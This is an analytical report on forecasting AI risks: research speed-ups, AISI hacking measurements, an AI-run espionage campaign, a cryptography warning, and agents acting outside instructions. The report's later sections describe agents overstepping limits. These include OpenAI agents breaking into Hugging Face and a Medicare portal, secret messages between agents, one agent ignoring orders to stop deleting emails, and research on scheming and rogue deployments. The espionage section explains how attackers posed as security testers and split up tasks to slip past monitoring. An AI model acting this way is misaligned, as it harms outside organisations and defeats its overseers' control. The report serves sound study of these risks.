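In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This put the company below its threshold of two years' progress in one year. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

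*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

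METR said only that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. Cotra, who attributed the assessment to her METR colleagues, went further and wrote that, based on their report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. As of 5 November, Anthropic had not said that it had crossed the threshold. That day, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood relative to the threshold.

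The published figures don't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the threshold covers all of the acceleration, 1.9 is too close to it to tell. If it covers only AI's contribution, the estimate of 1.6 is below it. At the top of METR's interval, where the total acceleration is 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1 for AI alone.

Anthropic had almost no time left to finish the security and monitoring measures it had planned for the threshold, because the estimate was just under 2 and its margin of error was so wide. An alarm set at 1.5 would have gone off by September, when Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card.

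AI 2027 would have given more notice. It forecast that algorithmic progress would become more than twice as fast during 2026, so anyone who took it seriously when it came out had about a year or more to prepare. Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of that timeline. The comparison is loose because METR measured total progress, not only progress from better algorithms. If algorithms had produced half of the earlier progress and the contribution of computation stayed the same, an overall speedup of 1.9 times would mean that algorithmic progress became 2.8 times as fast. That is close to the tripling that AI 2027 expected by January 2027, although AI didn't cause all of the speedup. Greenblatt's forecast would have given readers no reason to prepare for a doubling in 2026.

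### Success rates on real research work

The evidence from OpenAI is less favourable to the fast forecasts. In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. People still supplied most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra,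 according to the researchers who worked on them.

These figures come from everyday work, not a controlled test, so they also depend on which tasks researchers hand over, as OpenAI warns. The success charts in its first report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI points out. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed human help, according to Fortune (2026). The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers also had more computing power by then.

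Anthropic's figures look much better. It reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware stresses that nobody outside the company had audited the number. The two companies chose and scored their tasks differently, so the gap doesn't show that Claude is better at research.

### Testing Naam's comparison

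Naam used the companies' data to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. The benchmark trend implies about 9 hours at OpenAI and 6 hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

The benchmark figure in this comparison is also an estimate, which Naam derives from a capability index using the rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% time horizon. If the index overstated a model's ability by five points, the gap would be half as large. The longest 80% horizon that he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, OpenAI's gap is 15 times, though this understates the gap a little because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI used in October.

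The two sides also measure human time differently, since METR's testers are new to a project and a company's researchers know their own code. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times as fast, but argues that this can't explain 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. A tenfold difference could explain most of them, though, leaving gaps of about threefold and fourfold. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, shrinking the gap from 33-fold to threefold would reduce the lag between benchmarks and real work from about 18 months to about six.

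Real tasks may also be ambiguous or impossible, and tools may fail. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for this. The effect of that allowance depends heavily on the success rate. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and the measured 80% horizon would be a very poor measure of its ability.

OpenAI's table makes it possible to compare the two success rates. One can treat the shorter tasks as taking 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), and draw METR's S-curve through the two points for each month:

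| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that it fell increasingly behind the forecasts from June to October. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they require extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this calculation doesn't account for bad tasks. If a fifth of the October tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 44 minutes and the 50% horizon 4.1 hours.

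The gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work also depends on the success rate. At 50%, METR's latest result of about a working week (40 hours) is 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. At 80%, Naam's figure for the gap is 33 times. One reason may be that real work mixes very different kinds of task. An agent that usually fails at one kind of coding will fail at many short tasks too, which lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

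Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a task one can safely give an AI in a real research job. His exact multiples are much less certain. So is his claim that the gap is growing quickly, which holds at an 80% success rate but only weakly at 50%.

Agents with low success rates can also speed up research a lot. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. A researcher needs 15 minutes to give it to an agent and check the result, and does it by hand if the agent fails. With March's success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.6 hours, so the researcher works 1.2 times as fast. With October's 46%, it takes 1.9 hours, and the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. Running several agents at once would increase the gain, while unnoticed mistakes would reduce it.

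## AI-run cyberattacks

Trend measurements and threat monitoring cover AI-run cyberattacks over the same years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much hacking AI models can do on their own and how fast that ability is growing. AI companies investigate customers who use their models to attack other people's systems. The companies found attackers using AI for most of the work in a spying campaign about seven months before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on its own.

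### How AISI measures hacking ability

In each of AISI's shorter tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need, then calculates an 80% time horizon, as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. The limit understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain the most from more tokens. But without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

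AISI's estimate of the growth rate changed quickly:

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| May 2026 | No new figure, but two models "substantially exceeded both" trends | Unknown |

The February estimate covers models released since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. To check whether any one model was responsible for the estimate, AISI left out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure, 4.2 months. Neither check could show whether the next models would follow the trend, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not follow it.

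Both trends were far too low by mid-May 2026. Extending Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to that date from its release at the end of September 2025 gives roughly 31 minutes on the slower trend and 48 on the faster one. By then, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the token limit. GPT-5.5 had done the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

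Six tasks are too few to estimate the horizon precisely. A model that could solve only 60% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving six picked at random. The 80% horizon might therefore be below eight hours, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 48 minutes. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this suite how much longer tasks would have to be before these models began to fail. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

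### A simulated attack on a company

Because short tasks test one skill at a time and a real attack combines many, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which the model has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Models can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the short tasks.

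The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, and from its May update.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

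The first version averaged 22 steps, but its results varied widely. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. Someone who tracked only average steps would have seen a moderate improvement and missed the new ability to complete all 32.

A small gain in accuracy per step can have this effect, as in the earlier example of a 20-step break-in. Over 32 equally hard steps, 96.3% accuracy per step would lead to full success in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% would lead to it in 60%. The rise from three completions to six could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better nearly one time in five. However, the newer version also completed AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before.

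The simulation leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The network is small, the model already has access to it, and there are no defenders or security software. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If defenders had even a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps, they would stop 81% of attacks that would otherwise succeed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, and it is now building simulations with active defences.

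### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It published the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

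Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The attackers also had to catch Claude's mistakes. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, so a monitor that judged each request separately would have had little evidence of an attack. According to Anthropic's full report, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

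Some experts doubted that the AI was as independent as Anthropic claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa described the campaign as a hybrid, with people supervising the critical decisions, and argued that existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, an AI lecturer, found many details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought it was new for AI to direct so much of the work.

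The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude therefore did between 86% and 99% of the work. But by this measure, an ordinary password-cracking program that runs overnight would also do nearly all the work. People's share of the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal was much larger than their share of the time.

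The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's lack of transparency and said the report described things attackers could already do, according to CyberScoop. The report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would help other security teams look for the same attackers. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim about Claude's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The evidence that attackers used Claude to break into real organisations is fairly strong, though it comes from one company. Claude's exact share of the work is much less certain, and only Anthropic has the records needed to check it.

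### What attackers usually use AI for

Most attackers use AI in much simpler ways. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malicious software and other attack tools | 69% |
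| Disguising malicious code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare attacks, and much less often to make decisions inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

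The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of this increase. The score also includes points for how much the model could help with the harm, so a more capable model might raise it even if attackers asked for the same things. Attackers' methods changed less than the scores did. They used Claude somewhat more for exploring networks they had entered and 12% less for developing tools, but the median account used it for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

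These figures cover only the attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail. They exclude anyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computer. They would also miss any skilled group that avoided detection, so they probably understate the most advanced use.

Guru and colleagues also found that the number of techniques an attacker uses, a common warning sign, would not have flagged the espionage campaign. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out for the software it built around Claude to link one stage of an attack to the next. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect these chains of actions, which the standard catalogue does not include.

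### Whether real use lagged behind the tests

The lag varies widely depending on which test result it is measured from. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September, so the most advanced known attackers were at most about five months behind that result. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier that year, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack.

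There was no lag when measured from the simulated network attack. Mythos Preview first completed it in April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic detected attackers using a weaker model to break into real organisations. But AISI gave the models no help during its test, whereas GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and checked Claude's findings. The operators could also fail against most of their 30 targets and still succeed overall.

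Most attackers were further behind. When Guru and colleagues' study ended, six months after the campaign came to light, few accounts had used AI to move around inside a network. The lag for attacks that AI carries out with no human direction can't be measured yet, because the study contains no clear case of one. The study also ended just before Mythos Preview came out, and Anthropic controlled access to that model, which should have delayed its use by attackers. AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems in 2026, but no attacker had directed them to.

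AISI's trend would have been a poor warning of the espionage campaign. Its 8-month estimate dates from November 2025, two months after Anthropic detected the attackers. An earlier estimate might not have helped much either, because a 16-minute horizon seems far too short for a campaign in which Claude worked for hours at a time. The horizon measures what a model can do reliably and alone, but these attackers didn't need Claude to be reliable or to work without help.

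Monitoring detected the campaign while it was under way, early enough to ban accounts and alert the targets but too late to protect the organisations the attackers had already entered. Other organisations had to wait about two months for the public report. Trend data are more useful for slower measures, such as replacing old systems and improving basic security. AISI shares its measurements with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on these measures.

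### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could find them quickly. Governments and companies are therefore switching to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

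On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. The NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The NSA urged government agencies to upgrade to post-quantum methods, and to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies backed the call.

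Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its own findings on cryptography, and many people confused the two. Its models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack needs far more computation than any realistic computer could perform. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

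In early December, the main claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AI companies have made discoveries that weaken some encryption systems | Confirmed by the NSA |
| Anthropic's models found a theoretical weakness in two post-quantum standards | Published, and outside experts found no practical threat |
| The NSA was referring to Anthropic's published findings | Denied by British officials |
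| An AI company has broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a common size | Rumour, which no company or government has confirmed |

Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* linked the NSA's statement to Anthropic's findings. But on 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery behind the warning was different. British officials declined to give further details, so the public doesn't know which systems are affected, how badly, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

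The advice for everyone to move to post-quantum methods faster makes most sense if the weakness is in the older methods they replace. This is only a guess, since the NSA already wanted faster migration because of quantum computers. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing "new information". A company is unlikely to do that much work for a trivial finding, but its decision doesn't reveal what the finding was.

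Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces part of the earlier RSA rumour to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. On 24 November, he wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to find the prime numbers, but didn't know how much to believe them. He also said he was virtually certain that AI companies were holding back important results in cryptography, but later crossed that comment out. Elon Musk then said several people had told him that an AI company had broken RSA. Anthropic's papers, which didn't concern RSA, seemed to show that the alarm was false. Two days later, the NSA confirmed that there were unpublished discoveries, but not that they included the one in the rumour.

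Some people had warned of the general danger much earlier. In September 2025, the executive chairman of Post-Quantum, an encryption company, argued in TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* that AI might threaten encryption before quantum computers do. He didn't give a date or a probability, so nobody can score the prediction. His company also stood to gain from faster migration to new encryption.

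A trend forecast would have had little data to draw on. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an RSA challenge with an 896-bit key, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The standard formula for the best published method implies that a 2,048-bit key takes roughly 35 billion times as much computation, so the same chips would need about a billion years. Extrapolating from that kind of progress gives no reason to worry about RSA for a very long time, but a new mathematical method could suddenly make the calculation irrelevant. AI's rising scores in mathematics made such a discovery more likely, but they didn't show when it would come or which encryption method it would affect.

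Organisations could respond because they had already begun preparing for quantum computers. In June 2026, the White House ordered US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. For many organisations, this was about five years earlier than the previous deadline, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. In Britain, about 70% of internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Whitehouse insisted that organisations meet the existing deadlines, which fall in 2031 for Britain's highest-priority systems.

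Whether those deadlines are early enough depends on details that remain secret and on how long the data must stay private. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Upgrading can't protect copies that they have already stolen. If a hospital keeps using an older encryption method until the end of 2030 and its records must stay private for ten years, that method has to remain secure until the end of 2040.

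## AI agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, usually without a person approving each one. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without being told to. Trend forecasts gave little warning of these break-ins because they extend measurements of what models can do, and the number of incidents also depends on how models tend to behave.

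### Ability and tendency

A model's ability to do something is its chance of success when it tries. Its tendency is how often it tries when nobody has asked it to. A simple formula combines them:

expected incidents = N × p × s

N is the number of runs in which the model could overstep, p is the chance that it tries, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a developer has a million such runs, with p at 1 in 10,000 and s at 10%, it should expect 10 incidents. Raising s to 80% would increase that to 80. But if better training also cut p by a factor of 100, the developer should expect fewer than one.

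Benchmarks and time horizons are evidence about s. Nobody has a comparable trend line for p, partly because the same model's tendency varies so much with the circumstances. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Task difficulty also seems to matter. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

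Agents' tendency to act outside their instructions can also rise during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and communicated without permission, and that some had received rewards after doing so. If OpenAI had plotted the rates of this behavior during training, it could have extrapolated the trend. Outsiders can't do this because they don't see the training runs.

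Such incidents still can't happen until models are capable of them. A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, and the breaches that Anthropic later disclosed date back to the same month. A forecaster who correctly predicted when models would gain this ability would have known roughly when incidents could begin, but not how many to expect.

Researchers have run experiments to measure how likely models are to act outside their instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists several problems with these experiments. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and the scenarios are often artificial. Some prompts practically invite the model to play an evil AI, so the results show that it can behave badly when prompted but not that it usually would.

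### What people had forecast

People had described this kind of behaviour long before 2026, mostly without dates or numbers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that ordinary training methods, applied to goal-directed AI capable of scheming, had about a 25% chance of producing models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Nobody can score that forecast yet because it has no date and depends on a model's motives, which are very hard to verify.

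The AI 2027 scenario described a model in January 2027 that could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped from its developer. In the scenario, the developer's tests showed that the model could do this, but not that it would.

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the July attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. The match was only partial, because the agents came from a leading developer's own tests. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were, and it considered a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model.

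The most useful warning came from a study with inside access to AI companies. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It looked for conditions that would allow a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to contain in the following months.

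The July attack came less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, and it fits the warning fairly well. OpenAI knew its tests were running but didn't know the agents in them were working together to attack another company. But METR gave no probability, and "plausibly" is too vague to score the warning for accuracy. The companies could also have withdrawn from the exercise without anyone announcing it, and METR let them redact private information.

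METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from its own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the incidents if companies applied it. The evidence for this is limited because an agent that successfully hid what it did would probably not be in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

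### Counting incidents in public posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for incidents among ordinary users. They used open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its developers or users. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

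The researchers collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including any screenshots, and gave each a score out of 9. A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and that an ordinary mistake was a less plausible explanation. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments.

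| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Most of the 698 incidents were borderline, with 516 scoring 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which included nothing like this.

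The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. At that pace, the count would double about every 52 days. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

### How far to trust the count

To limit false positives, the researchers told Opus to choose the lower score when in doubt, to assume an ordinary error when that was an equally likely explanation, and to mark down jokes, advertising and posts with unclear context. They also compared its scores with those of two human experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus's agreement with their combined score was 0.77.

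This shows that Opus applies the scoring rules about as well as a person does. It doesn't show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine, because the experts saw the same screenshots as Opus and could also have believed a fake. The test is also too small for such a rare event. Only 0.49% of the posts that Opus read scored 5 or more, so if it wrongly passed one harmless post in 400, about half of the 895 would be false alarms. Even a perfect result on 52 harmless posts couldn't rule out an error rate of 5%.

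But a steady error rate can't explain the growth. The number of posts that Opus read rose 1.7-fold, and false alarms would have risen by about as much. If half of the first month's 65 incidents were false alarms, genuine incidents would have had to rise about eightfold to reach the last month's total.

Wider use is a much better explanation. Several new models designed for agent work came out during those five months, as did OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and became 1.6 times as likely to post about a bad experience, the count would rise 4.8-fold, almost as much as it did, with no change in the models' tendency to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly adjusted for attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of posts that passed the first filter. That ratio still nearly tripled, but the adjustment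 doesn't account for how much people used agents. As they acknowledge, measuring the tendency would require a count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, and only AI companies could supply that count.

The count may also be too low. Many users never post about an incident, employers often forbid sharing work transcripts, and X overrepresents people who work in technology. An undercount matters little for the trend if the share of incidents that people post stays about the same, but a viral story can change that share within days.

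The data are better evidence that certain behaviour happens outside experiments at all. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, and another AI system pretended to be a different model for seven hours. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and the worst cases were often the hardest to classify. For example, an Amazon programming agent caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system, but this may have been bad judgement rather than scheming.

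### Detecting a loss of control from outside

*Signals in the Noise*, a broader study of open-source detection from June 2026, also discusses the Amazon outage. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) treat it as an example of a system that caused disruption after deployment even though it was working as designed. They consider whether anyone was watching the agent after deployment more important than whether it was scheming.

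Researchers interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and weapons monitoring, and identified 12 signs that an AI system might be operating outside human control. They prioritized three kinds of monitoring: collecting users' transcripts, looking for unexpected connections or copies of an AI system on cloud infrastructure, and comparing what a system reports with what it actually does. The experts had most confidence in watching traffic to the small number of cloud providers that run leading models. But much of the best evidence is in companies' private records, and a model run on someone's own hardware leaves far less for outsiders to see.

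Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They also say that nobody has validated their frameworks against a real case, because no case has been confirmed. Without confirmed cases, a detection rate can't be calculated.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues published this on 23 June, five days after an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, but neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the entry yet. That incident and the Hugging Face attack in July may not count as a full loss of control. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI was able to stop its test runs. The July attack is still a useful test of the transcript method, which would almost certainly have missed it because the agents were talking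 to each other inside a company's tests, with no user there to take a screenshot.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table gives the delays for four sets of incidents in 2026. Delays count from the first day of the event.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Public knew | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July (at most 5 days) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) | Victim |
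| Australian Medicare portal, entered by an OpenAI agent | 18 June | 11 August (54 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September (98 days) | Developer |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July (3 to 4 months) | Unclear |
| Breaches by Google's models | May | Unclear | Unclear | September (3 to 5 months) | Unclear |

Anthropic announced its breaches and Google confirmed its own, but it is unclear whether anyone else had noticed them first. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

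Hugging Face noticed the attack because it used language models to sort through its security alerts. It then had to work out what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the company's requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

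OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by accident. On 19 July, a security alert led it to investigate agents in its network. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during the investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI then realised that the agents were its own.

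An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia is investigating why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its agents' past activity. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

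OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to find the breach and the other 30 to tell anyone in the Australian government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. OpenAI reported the breach by emailing a public address that researchers normally use to report security flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The agency then took five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity.

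### Warnings before the July attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and some agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same kind of messages, but they decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the earlier messages were, and the attack began six days later.

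The June alert therefore gave 14 days of lead time and the May observation about six weeks, both far longer than it takes to stop a test. Monitoring detected the problem in time, but nobody with the power to act recognised what it meant.

The details of these missed warnings come from OpenAI itself. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR has since urged companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

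### What changed afterwards

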